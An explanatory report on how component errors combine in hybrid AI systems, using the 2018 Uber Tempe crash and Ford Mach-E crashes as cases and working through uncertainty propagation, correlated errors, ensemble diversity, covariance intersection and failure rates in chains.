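# Error propagation in hybrid AI systems: how component errors combine, cancel and align

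## What is a hybrid AI system, and how can its parts be wrong?

A hybrid AI system produces its output by combining several components, at least some of them learned from data. A component may be a trained model, a set of hand-written rules, a sensor with its software, a search procedure or an AI agent. Each component is wrong some of the time, and the study of error propagation is about how those errors affect the system's output. Errors can cancel, pass from one component to the next, or coincide. When they coincide, the system may fail far more often, or far more badly, than you would expect from each component's record alone.

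On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software merged their data, sorted each detected object into a class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other"), predicted where the object would go next, and planned the car's motion around that prediction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

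The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, but never became pedestrian. The wrong label alone might have done little harm, but the path predictor relied on an object's tracking history, and each time the label changed, the software dropped the earlier history from its new prediction. The predictor therefore kept starting afresh, treating her as either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction kept her out of the car's path. The planner then plotted a course around her, but 0.3 seconds later that course was no longer possible. The software was also designed to suppress emergency braking for one second at that point, to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

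The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The Tempe crash therefore doesn't isolate the effect of component errors, but the record shows how a wrong label in one component led to a wrong path in the next and a missing brake command at the end.

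### What counts as hybrid

Many researchers use "hybrid AI" more narrowly, for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules and logic. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the term for this combination, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) uses it for language models coupled with rules. This field is usually called neurosymbolic AI. One of its best-known products is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. *Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes it as a language model guiding a symbolic deduction engine through olympiad-level problems. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet (2025) observed that the field had no generally accepted formal definition of its models, and proposed one.

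Software engineers use a broader term, "compound AI system", and they also disagree about how much it covers. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, requires only multiple interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the components into models, algorithms that route requests and combine results, and tools such as databases or code execution. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) puts large language models at the core, a definition that would exclude the Tempe car. There is little reason to define the term so narrowly when tracing errors, because a wrong distance or label causes problems downstream whatever kind of component produced it. This report therefore uses "hybrid" in the broad sense, which includes a chatbot with a search index, or two vision models whose outputs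 are averaged by a few lines of code.

Still, it matters that some components are learned. An engineer can check a conventional component against a written functional specification, but a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, and no set covers every possible input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several resulting sources of error. Training data have gaps, and the people who label them make mistakes. Learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A model can also rely on an accidental cue, as when one classifier told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. The signal itself may also be ambiguous, as with a distant object in fog. The report concludes that learned components inherently have significant error rates, and that the design of the surrounding system has to allow for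 them.

### Three arrangements

Components arranged in series form a chain, and the system succeeds only if every needed step succeeds. The Tempe software ran from detection through classification and path prediction to planning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses another chain, an image captioning system in which an object detector passes its output to a language model and a third component ranks the resulting captions.

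In a redundant arrangement, components do the same job in parallel, so one can compensate for another's error. The Tempe car could have had this redundancy, because Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into it, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real benefit would probably have been smaller.

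How much a second component helps depends on the rule that combines the outputs. Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the subject of the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), has a radar and a camera that both detect obstacles ahead. Its collision warning can sound on radar evidence alone if the object is moving, but its automatic emergency braking needs high confidence from the two sensors combined. This stricter rule makes needless braking rarer, since one sensor's false alarm will seldom trigger it. But one sensor's miss can also keep the car from braking, so for missed obstacles the pair behaves more like a chain than like a sensor with a backup.

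In a feedback arrangement, a component's output returns as input to an earlier component, either directly or through the outside world. *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) describes a trend of language models calling theorem provers or other tools to check what they have generated. If a rejected draft goes back to the model for another attempt, the model and the tool form a loop. Every self-driving car also forms a loop, because the planner's commands move the car, which changes what the sensors register next. The National Academies recommend making use of this. When the vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the car should slow down and approach, which may give the cameras a good enough view to identify it.

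### A running example

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle. A camera model and a lidar model each estimate the distance to it, software combines the two estimates, and a planner uses the result to decide whether to brake and how hard. Each model's estimates scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 1 m, and each model completely fails to detect 1 obstacle in 100. These numbers are made up for illustration, and they are the same for both models only to keep the arithmetic simple. A real lidar usually measures distance much more precisely than a camera model can infer it.

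Even this small example contains all three arrangements. The two models are redundant, together they are in series with the planner, and the planner's braking feeds back into the next pair of measurements.

### Kinds of error

An error is the difference between a component's output and the correct output. It can be a numerical deviation, as when the camera model reports 41 m for an obstacle 40 m away, or a wrong answer, such as labelling a pedestrian "bicycle" or failing to detect an obstacle. Numerical errors have a size and a direction, so two errors in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel. For example, if one reading is a metre too long and another is a metre too short, their average is correct. Labels can't be combined this way because "vehicle" and "bicycle" have no average, so the system has to choose between them or gather more evidence.

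One kind of error can turn into the other as it passes through a system. Planners often contain thresholds, such as a distance below which the car brakes hard. A half-metre error can change whether the car brakes hard when the distance is near the threshold, but has almost no effect when it is far from it.

A numerical error has two parts, random scatter and bias. Scatter varies from case to case and averages out over many readings, while bias stays the same. If a slight tilt in the camera's mounting adds 0.5 m to every distance reading, averaging a hundred readings removes most of the scatter but leaves the 0.5 m bias. A component with small scatter and large bias gives readings that agree closely with one another but are all wrong. In the running example, the bias is zero unless the text gives one.

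A component's error also differs from a system failure, which is an output of the whole system that its users cannot tolerate. Most errors never become failures. If the camera model is off by a metre while the obstacle is still 80 m away, the car brakes a moment early or late and nobody notices. In Tempe, the wrong labels led to harm because a rule dropped the tracking history when a label changed. Uber has since changed the software to keep the history, which should make the same mislabelling less dangerous.

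A system can also fail while its components work as designed. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's Mach-E does not slow down for stationary vehicles, even ones the sensors have detected. Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because signs and bridge abutments can look like stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a false detection endangers the traffic behind. In early 2024, two Mach-Es, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. The Philadelphia car's data first show the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before the collision, so its sensing was also late. Investigators put the driver's inattention first among the causes of both crashes, along with the driver's impairment from alcohol in Philadelphia. A list of component errors would still leave out the rule about stationary vehicles, because Ford deliberately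 traded one risk against another.

### Probability, spread and dependence

The basic measure for wrong answers is the probability of error, the share of cases that a component gets wrong in the long run. This probability depends on the mix of cases. For example, if a tenth of obstacles appear at night, a model that misses 1 in 1,000 by day and about 1 in 11 at night will miss about 1 in 100 overall. If more of the obstacles appeared at night, the overall rate would rise even though the model was the same.

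Many learned components also attach a probability to each output. The National Academies call these probabilities well calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, if a component gives a 0.99 probability that a set of places includes a pedestrian's destination, the set should include it in 99 of 100 such cases. A planner can use calibrated probabilities to brake earlier when the prediction is less certain, but overconfident ones will lead it to take risks that nobody intended.

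The usual measure of numerical errors is the standard deviation, which describes how widely the errors scatter around their average. If they follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two. In the running example, this means each model's estimate falls within 2 m of the true distance about 19 times in 20 and misses by more than 3 m about 3 times in 1,000. In practice, large errors are often more common than the bell curve predicts, so the 3-in-1,000 figure is the least reliable.

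None of these measures shows how two components err together. Two errors are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose the camera model and the lidar model each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their misses are independent, the lidar model misses 1 in 100 whether or not the camera model has missed the same obstacle, so both miss it once in 10,000. If some obstacles are hard for both models, they miss the same obstacle more often, even though each model's own miss rate is unchanged. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 obstacles under independence and under one invented degree of dependence.

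| Outcome | Independent misses | Dependent misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both models detect the obstacle | 9,801 | 9,820 |
| Only the camera model misses it | 99 | 80 |
| Only the lidar model misses it | 99 | 80 |
| Both models miss it | 1 | 20 |

Each model misses 100 obstacles in both columns, but the two models miss the same obstacle twenty times as often in the right-hand column. In that column, the lidar model misses 1 in 5 of the obstacles that the camera model misses.

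Correlation, written ρ, summarizes such a relation as a number from -1 to 1. A positive value means that two errors tend to rise and fall together, a negative value means that one tends to rise as the other falls, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. For the right-hand column, with a miss counted as 1 and a detection as 0, ρ is about 0.19. Most people would call that weak, but it makes double misses twenty times as common. A correlation of 0 does not guarantee independence either. If heavy rain makes both distance errors larger but leaves their directions to chance, ρ is 0, even though a large error in one model is good evidence that the rain is affecting the other model too.

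A developer who tests each model separately cannot distinguish the two columns, because each model misses 1 obstacle in 100 in both. Distinguishing them requires running both models on the same large set of obstacles. Even with 1,000 obstacles, the expected number of double misses is 0.1 under independence and only 2 under the dependence in the table.

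## How do numerical error margins combine?

In the running example, the planner must calculate how hard to brake. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with distance d left, needs a deceleration of at least v²/(2d) to stop in time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 40 m, this is 5 m/s². Both v and d are estimates, so the result also has an error margin. The size of that margin depends on the margins of v and d, how sensitive the result is to each, and whether their errors are correlated.

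### The propagation law

Adding 1 m to the distance lowers the required deceleration by about 0.125 m/s². Adding 1 m/s to the speed raises it by about 0.5 m/s². The numbers -0.125 and 0.5 are the deceleration's sensitivities to distance and speed. They are the partial derivatives of v²/(2d), which are -v²/(2d²) for distance and v/d for speed.

The same idea works for any output y = f(x₁, ..., xₙ). If the inputs have small errors e₁, ..., eₙ and the sensitivities are c₁, ..., cₙ, a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) gives the output's error:

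error of y ≈ c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + ... + cₙeₙ

Suppose that the errors average zero over many cases. Squaring both sides and taking the long-run average turns each eᵢ² into the variance σᵢ², which is the square of the standard deviation. Each product eᵢeⱼ turns into the covariance, which equals ρσᵢσⱼ. For two inputs, the result is:

σ_y² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + 2c₁c₂ρσ₁σ₂

With more inputs, each input adds a squared term and each pair of inputs adds a term like the last one. The standard Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM; JCGM, 2008) calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty. The law applies even when f exists only as an algorithm and nobody can write it down. An engineer can measure a sensitivity, even in a learned planner, by changing one input, holding the others constant and recording how far the output moves.

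The sign of the last term determines whether errors align or cancel, and it depends on the sensitivities as well as on ρ. If the standard deviation is 1 m for the distance and 0.5 m/s for the speed, multiplying each by its sensitivity gives contributions of 0.125 and 0.25 m/s² to the error in the required deceleration.

| Correlation between the distance and speed errors | Standard deviation of the required deceleration |
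|---:|---:|
| -0.8 | 0.36 m/s² |
| 0 | 0.28 m/s² |
| 0.8 | 0.17 m/s² |

Here a positive correlation reduces the combined error, because overstating the distance lowers the calculated deceleration while overstating the speed raises it. A camera model that misjudges the scale of the scene would produce both errors together. If it puts the obstacle at 41 m and the speed at 20.5 m/s, both 2.5 per cent too high, the calculated deceleration is 5.125 m/s², compared with about 5.25 m/s² if only the speed were too high.

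Two errors align when the product c₁c₂ρ is positive and cancel when it is negative. The same correlation can therefore reduce the error in one calculation and increase it in another. Suppose the car estimates its closing speed by subtracting two distance readings taken half a second apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The sensitivities have opposite signs. With independent errors, the closing speed has a standard deviation of 2.8 m/s, but with ρ = 0.8 it is only 1.3 m/s. A constant bias, such as the half metre from a tilted camera, cancels completely. If the planner averages the readings instead, both sensitivities are positive and the same correlation increases the error.

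### Worst-case addition and root-sum-square

If the errors are independent, the covariance terms are zero, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. Engineers call this root-sum-square addition, and in the braking example it gives √(0.125² + 0.25²) = 0.28 m/s². Worst-case addition sums the absolute values of the contributions, which gives 0.375 m/s². The gap between the two methods widens as the number of components grows. Ten equal, independent contributions add up to 3.2 times one of them by root-sum-square, but to 10 times by worst-case addition.

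Root-sum-square is right when the errors are independent and the margins are standard deviations. Worst-case addition is right when the margins are hard limits and the designer needs a guarantee that the output will stay within bounds. It also works for standard deviations if the errors are perfectly correlated and all push the output the same way. For any other correlation, it gives an upper limit on the output's standard deviation, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. That limit may be far too high. A planner that added ten equal, independent errors this way would use a margin about three times wider than necessary and brake too early.

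Using root-sum-square on correlated errors is the more dangerous mistake, and JCGM gives a simple example. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. If the standard is slightly off, all ten are off by the same amount in the same direction. The uncertainty of the total is therefore 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Root-sum-square gives 0.32 ohm, about a third of the correct value.

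Learned components can share a reference in the same way. If the developers of the camera and lidar models took the "true" distances in their training data from one survey instrument, any error in that instrument would enter both models. JCGM's remedy is to treat the shared influence as a separate input with its own margin and sensitivity. The remaining errors are then independent, and the calculation no longer needs a correlation between them. This only works for known influences. JCGM notes that an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be included in the calculation but still contributes to the error.

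### Where the straight line fails

The law assumes that f is nearly straight over the range of the errors. At 40 m, a 1 m error satisfies this easily. Now suppose the car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, so that it again needs to decelerate at 5 m/s². The sensitivity to distance has grown to -0.5 m/s² per metre. If the distance estimate is 3 m too short, the straight-line approximation gives a required deceleration of 6.5 m/s², but the formula gives 7.1. If the estimate is 3 m too long, the approximation gives 3.5 and the formula gives 3.8. The two distance errors average zero, but the two formula results average about 5.5 instead of 5, because the curvature of f turns scatter in the input into bias in the output.

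The approximation fails near thresholds. Suppose the planner brakes hard whenever the estimated distance falls below 40 m, and the obstacle is at 41 m. A tiny change in the distance doesn't change the command, so the sensitivity is zero and the law gives the command zero uncertainty. Yet with a standard deviation of 1 m, about 16 per cent of the estimates fall below 40 m and trigger hard braking. At exactly 40 m, the sensitivity is undefined. Class labels also behave like thresholds, which is one reason the law covers only part of what can go wrong in a hybrid system.

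For moderate curvature, JCGM adds higher-order terms to the law. Robotics ran into the limits of linearization early because the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, depends on it. In *Unscented Filtering and Nonlinear Estimation*, Julier and Uhlmann concluded from more than 35 years of experience with this filter that it is reliable only for systems that are almost linear between updates. Their alternative, the unscented transformation, sends a few carefully chosen input values through the full function and computes the output's mean and spread from the results. A Monte Carlo calculation does the same with many random inputs, and JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out that method as a supplement to the GUM. With the threshold above, a Monte Carlo calculation would find the 16 per cent directly. It needs more computing, and someone must still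 specify how the input errors depend on one another. If the simulation draws dependent errors independently, it repeats the resistor mistake.

### Averaging several estimates

Averaging is the simplest way to combine redundant components. Take n estimates of the same distance, each with standard deviation σ, and let every pair have correlation ρ. Each sensitivity is 1/n. The n squared terms in the law add up to σ²/n. There are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, each contributing 2ρσ²/n², so together they add (1 - 1/n)ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore:

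σ²(1/n + (1 - 1/n)ρ)

The first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second part grows towards ρσ². If the correlation is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many estimates are averaged. The table gives the standard deviation of the average when each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
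| 2 | 0.71 m | 0.77 m | 0.95 m |
| 5 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 0.92 m |
| 10 | 0.32 m | 0.53 m | 0.91 m |
| 100 | 0.10 m | 0.46 m | 0.90 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 0.45 m | 0.89 m |

At ρ = 0.8, averaging a hundred models is only slightly better than averaging two. The floor ρσ² equals the variance of an average of 1/ρ independent estimates, so even an unlimited number of models can do no better than 1.25 independent ones at ρ = 0.8, or five at ρ = 0.2. Negative correlation would be better than independence, but a large group can't have much of it, because ρ can't fall below -1/(n - 1) if it is the same for every pair.

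The floor comes from the error that the models share. Two errors with a correlation of 0.8 behave as if each were the sum of a shared part, with a standard deviation of 0.89 m, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 0.45 m. Averaging reduces the independent parts but not the shared part. The shared part might come from a wrong estimate of the car's pitch that both models use, in which case a third model with the same input would have it too.

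ρ doesn't measure bias, because calculating a correlation first subtracts each component's average error. A bias that all the models share remains after averaging across models, just as it does after averaging across readings. If a hundred models with independent random errors all read 0.5 m too long on average, the random error of their mean would be only 0.1 m, but its typical total error (root mean squared error) would still be 0.51 m.

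JCGM points out that a random error in one measurement may become systematic in another that uses its result. For example, if a technician calibrates a camera once, the random error in that calibration carries over into every later reading until someone repeats the calibration.

### Why agreement can mislead

Many systems compare redundant outputs and raise an alarm if they differ too much. In the running example, the difference between the two distance estimates has a variance of 2σ²(1 - ρ). Its standard deviation is 1.41 m if the errors are independent but only 0.63 m at ρ = 0.8, because the shared part of the error cancels in the subtraction. Positive correlation therefore makes the estimates agree more closely even though it makes their average less accurate.

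Suppose that the alarm goes off when the estimates differ by more than 2 m, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The expected counts for 10,000 obstacles are:

| Outcome | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The two estimates differ by more than 2 m | 1,573 | 16 |
| Their average is wrong by more than 2 m | 47 | 350 |

Large errors in the average become about seven times as common, while alarms become about a hundred times rarer. An operator who judged the system by its alarms would conclude it had improved.

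If the two models have equal standard deviations and their errors jointly follow a bell curve, the difference between their estimates is statistically independent of the error in their average, whatever the correlation between their errors. A 3 m disagreement about a particular obstacle then doesn't help you estimate how wrong the average is. Comparing the estimates is still useful because a component that breaks down usually starts to differ from its partner, but the comparison is far better for detecting a fault in one component than for confirming that the combined estimate is accurate.

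Unusually close agreement between two models can be a warning that their errors are correlated. If tests have shown that each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 m, but the difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of only 0.63 m in use, the formula for the difference implies a correlation of 0.8. This assumes that the models' individual margins haven't changed since the tests. Measuring ρ directly requires cases where the true distance is known, because ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The outputs of any two competent distance models correlate strongly because both follow the true distance.

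### Error, disagreement and diversity

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in ensembles, which are groups of models that do the same task and pool their outputs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the spread of the members' outputs around their average the ensemble's ambiguity. For a plain average of numerical outputs, they showed that on every single input:

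squared error of the average = average squared error of the members - ambiguity

If the true distance is 40 m and the two models estimate 39 m and 41 m, each has a squared error of 1. The ambiguity is also 1, so the average has no error. If they instead estimate 41 m and 43 m, the squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The ambiguity is again 1, so the squared error of the average is 4. The models disagree by 2 m in both cases, so an observer who didn't know the true distance couldn't tell which average was correct.

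Since the ambiguity is never negative, the average's squared error can't exceed the mean of its members' squared errors. But the average can easily do worse than the best member. In the second case, the first model is off by 1 m and the average by 2 m.

The identity also lets an observer detect error without knowing the right answer. The members' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement proves that at least one member is wrong. However, Krogh and Vedelsby noted that low ambiguity does not necessarily imply low error. They trained five networks on a square wave, choosing each new training example from 800 random candidates by taking the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better than with randomly chosen examples. This was a toy problem with one input variable, but it shows that disagreement is useful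 for finding inputs that deserve attention.

Their attempt to create disagreement on purpose worked less well. They withheld different examples from each network, hoping the added disagreement would outweigh the accuracy each network lost by training on less data. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples left the ensemble's error about the same, while other set-ups raised or lowered it.

The ambiguity identity describes one set of trained models. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, asked what error to expect before training, when chance still decides which examples each model will see. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining's *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition* gives the answer for n models, leaving aside noise in the correct answers:

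expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance)/n + (1 - 1/n)(average covariance)

With equal variances σ² and a common correlation ρ, the last two terms together equal the variance of an average derived above. The first term is the bias that averaging cannot remove. Adding more models therefore reduces only the variance term.

These results hold for squared error and plain averages, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complained that people often cite the ambiguity identity as the reason why all ensembles work. They proved a more general version:

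expected loss = average bias + average variance - diversity

(Noise in the correct answers again adds a separate term.) Diversity is the expected disagreement among the members, and its exact form depends on how the task measures error. In the running example, the average variance is 1 m². Diversity is 0.5 m² if the errors are independent and 0.1 m² at ρ = 0.8, and subtracting it leaves 0.5 and 0.9 m², as before. The formula also covers cross-entropy, the usual error measure for models that output probabilities, if the system combines the probabilities by a normalized geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean. It does not apply to majority voting on discrete answers, where the effect of disagreement depends on which answer is correct.

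Diversity is subtracted from an ensemble's error, but Wood and colleagues argue against simply maximising it, because the things that raise diversity usually change average bias and variance as well. When they enlarged an ensemble of decision trees that predicted house prices, average bias and variance stayed constant and diversity accounted for the whole improvement. But when they compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks on handwritten digits, the larger networks did better despite being less diverse, because each was more accurate. For a vehicle, this means that a poor third distance model isn't worth adding just because its errors differ from those of the other two.

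### Merging estimates when the correlation is unknown

So far ρ has been a known number. In practice, a component often receives an estimate with an error margin attached and no information about what it has in common with the other estimates. The usual rule for merging two independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ is:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

The merged estimate weights each input by the inverse of its variance (1/P₁ and 1/P₂), so the more precise one counts for more. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of 1 m, the merged variance P is 0.5 m², which is a standard deviation of 0.71 m. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out, using the same numbers, that the smaller variance is unjustified if both inputs are copies of one estimate, because the second copy adds no information.

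Systems that exchange estimates can create such copies without anyone noticing. Suppose cars A and B each measure the distance to the same obstacle from the same spot, with independent errors of 1 m. B sends its estimate to A, which merges the two and correctly reports an error margin of 0.71 m. A then sends the result back, and B merges it with its own original estimate as if the two were independent. B now reports a margin of √(1/3) = 0.58 m. But B has counted its own measurement twice, giving it a weight of two thirds against one third for A's. The true standard deviation is 0.75 m, slightly worse than the 0.71 m before the last exchange. Engineers call this double counting, and each further round of exchange would shrink the reported margin again without any new measurement.

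Overconfidence does further damage over time. In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated a van turning left at a junction while a car and a truck tracked it and exchanged estimates. Merging the estimates as if they were independent worked fairly well at first. As double counting built up, the car's tracker understated its error so much that it gave new measurements too little weight, and its estimate of the van's path overshot the turn. This was a single run, though the researchers consider the outcome typical.

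Besides shared data, Forsling and colleagues list interference between sensors and common process noise as sources of the problem. Common process noise arises even if two trackers never communicate, because both predict where the van will go next, and if it swerves unexpectedly, both predictions are wrong in the same direction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds the reuse of map data. Recording every such link soon becomes impossible in a large network of vehicles.

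Julier and Uhlmann proposed a way to merge estimates without that record, called covariance intersection. It changes the usual rule by adding a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 - ω)/P₂

The two weights add up to 1, so information that both estimates contain counts only once. The user normally picks the ω that makes P as small as possible. If P₁ and P₂ do not understate the variances of the two estimates, the true variance of the merged estimate is never larger than P, whatever the correlation.

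For a single quantity, the proof is short. The merged estimate weights the first input by a = ωP/P₁ and the second by b = (1 - ω)P/P₂. At worst, the two errors are perfectly correlated and add in full, so the true variance is at most (aσ₁ + bσ₂)². For any s and t, (s + t)² is at most s²/ω + t²/(1 - ω). When s = aσ₁ and t = bσ₂, this upper bound equals P, so the true variance is at most P. Forsling and colleagues prove the same for estimates of several quantities at once.

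This safety can make the margin wider than necessary. For the camera and lidar models at 1 m each, every choice of ω gives P = 1, so covariance intersection produces a margin of 1 m, no better than either model alone. If the errors are independent, the true margin is 0.71 m and the planner's margin is 41 per cent too wide. At ρ = 0.8 the true margin is 0.95 m, so 1 m is nearly right.

If one estimate is better than the other, covariance intersection keeps only the better one. Suppose that at dusk the camera model's standard deviation rises to 2 m while the lidar model's stays at 1 m, so the variances are 4 and 1. The usual rule gives the lidar model 80 per cent of the weight and calculates a merged standard deviation of 0.89 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is 1.06 m, which is worse than the lidar model alone. Covariance intersection gives the camera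 model zero weight, so the standard deviation stays at 1 m.

Covariance intersection does more than discard the weaker estimate when the estimates have several dimensions and each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a camera locates a pedestrian to within 0.2 m across the road but only 1 m along it, and a radar does the reverse. Each sensor's precision, the inverse of variance, is 25 per m² in its strong direction and 1 per m² in its weak one. In each direction, the usual rule adds the two precisions to get 26, which gives an error of 0.20 m. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ averages them to get 13, which gives 0.28 m. The variance is twice the usual rule's, but the error is still far smaller than either sensor's 1 m error in its weak direction.

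The margin is wider than 0.2 m because it has to hold in every direction. The car could take the position along the road from the radar and the position across it from the camera, which would give a margin of 0.2 m in each of those directions. But if the two errors moved together perfectly, they would combine to 0.28 m along the diagonal, which the wider margin covers.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist. Any further improvement requires some knowledge of how the estimates' errors are related. If tests show that the correlation between the two distance models never exceeds 0.5, the variance formula for an average guarantees 0.87 m instead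 of 1 m. According to Ajgl and Straka's *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024), the theory for such partial knowledge is less settled than the theory for none.

Covariance intersection also assumes that each component's reported margin is correct. If the camera model reports a margin of 1 m when its errors are 2 m, the merged margin can be too small as well. Learned components often report margins that are too small, so their individual margins need checking before any rule for merging them can be safe.

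## How do errors pass along a chain of components?

The propagation law covers numerical errors, but many components produce labels, commands or answers that are either right or wrong. The product rule, the usual estimate for a chain of such components, multiplies the success rates of the steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the estimated success rate for the whole chain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

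Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the rule in reverse. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a system can complete with an overall success rate s is:

H = ln s / ln p

For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. The feasible chain becomes ten times longer, though the improvement in p would hardly show in a test of single steps.

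The 37 per cent figure assumes that the steps are equally reliable, that they fail independently, that the result depends on every step, and that no later step repairs an earlier error. If the steps are not equally reliable, you can multiply their different rates instead. The other three assumptions matter more, because the true success rate can be far from 37 per cent if any of them is false.

### Masking and enlarging

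Take a chain of two components. The upstream one is right with probability p. The downstream one is right with probability a after a right upstream output, and with probability b after a wrong one. Then:

P(right) = p·a + (1 - p)·b

The product rule is the case b = 0, in which every upstream error ruins the result. In the running example, suppose the combined distance estimate is good enough on 99 per cent of approaches and the planner brakes properly on 99.9 per cent of those. The overall success rate then depends on what the planner does on the remaining 1 per cent.

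| Planner's success rate after a wrong distance (b) | Braking failures in 10,000 approaches |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 10 |

The distance estimate is wrong on 100 of the 10,000 approaches in every row. At b = 0.8, the planner masks 80 of those errors, so the whole system fails less often than the distance estimate does. The planner can mask an error when, for example, the car is still far from the point where it has to brake hard.

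A downstream component can also enlarge an error by turning one wrong input into several wrong outputs. In the Tempe crash, the path predictor lost an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Suppose 1 label in 100 is wrong, and each wrong label spoils the prediction for that moment and the next four. If the spoiled stretches don't overlap, 5 predictions in 100 are wrong, even if the predictor is perfect when it has a full history. Each stage in a chain multiplies a small numerical error by that stage's sensitivity, so three stages that each double the error make it eight times larger, and three that each halve it reduce it to an eighth.

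Testing a component on correct inputs measures a but not b. To measure b, a developer has to feed the component the kinds of errors that the upstream component makes, or estimate their effect with a statistical model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, looked for signs of propagation in four open-source systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue. They corrupted the inputs, estimated each module's uncertainty, and compared it with the error in the system's final output. Uncertainty correlated strongly with the final error for only some modules. Masking could explain the weak correlations, but so could poor uncertainty estimates, so the comparison doesn't measure b.

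Even a small chance of recovery makes a large difference in a long chain. Suppose each step updates a single value, such as the car's estimate of its position. If the current value is right, the next one is right with probability 0.99. If the current value is wrong, the next one is right with probability b, which is the chance of recovery.

| Chance of recovery at each step (b) | Probability that the value is right at step 100 |
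|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

With any recovery, the success rate stops falling at b/(1 - a + b), where new errors and repairs balance. The probability that all 100 values are right is still 37 per cent in every row. The success rate is the relevant figure for tracking a car's current position, and the probability that all values are right is the relevant one for a ledger, where every line must be correct.

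### Coincident failures in a chain

Suppose two stages each fail on 10 per cent of inputs, meaning that the stage would give a wrong output even if its own input were correct. If every such failure makes the final result wrong, the chain's failure rate depends on how often both stages fail on the same input. The table also shows a redundant arrangement with the same failure rates, where only one component needs to be right.

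| How the failures fall | Chain fails | Redundant pair fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| On different inputs | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 19% | 1% |
| On the same inputs | 10% | 10% |

The two failure rates in each row add up to 20 per cent. A chain fails when at least one stage does, so its failure rate is the sum of the stages' failure rates minus the rate at which both fail together. A redundant pair fails only when both components do, so its failure rate is the rate at which both fail together. When failures coincide more often, the chain therefore fails less often and the redundant pair fails more often, by the same amount.

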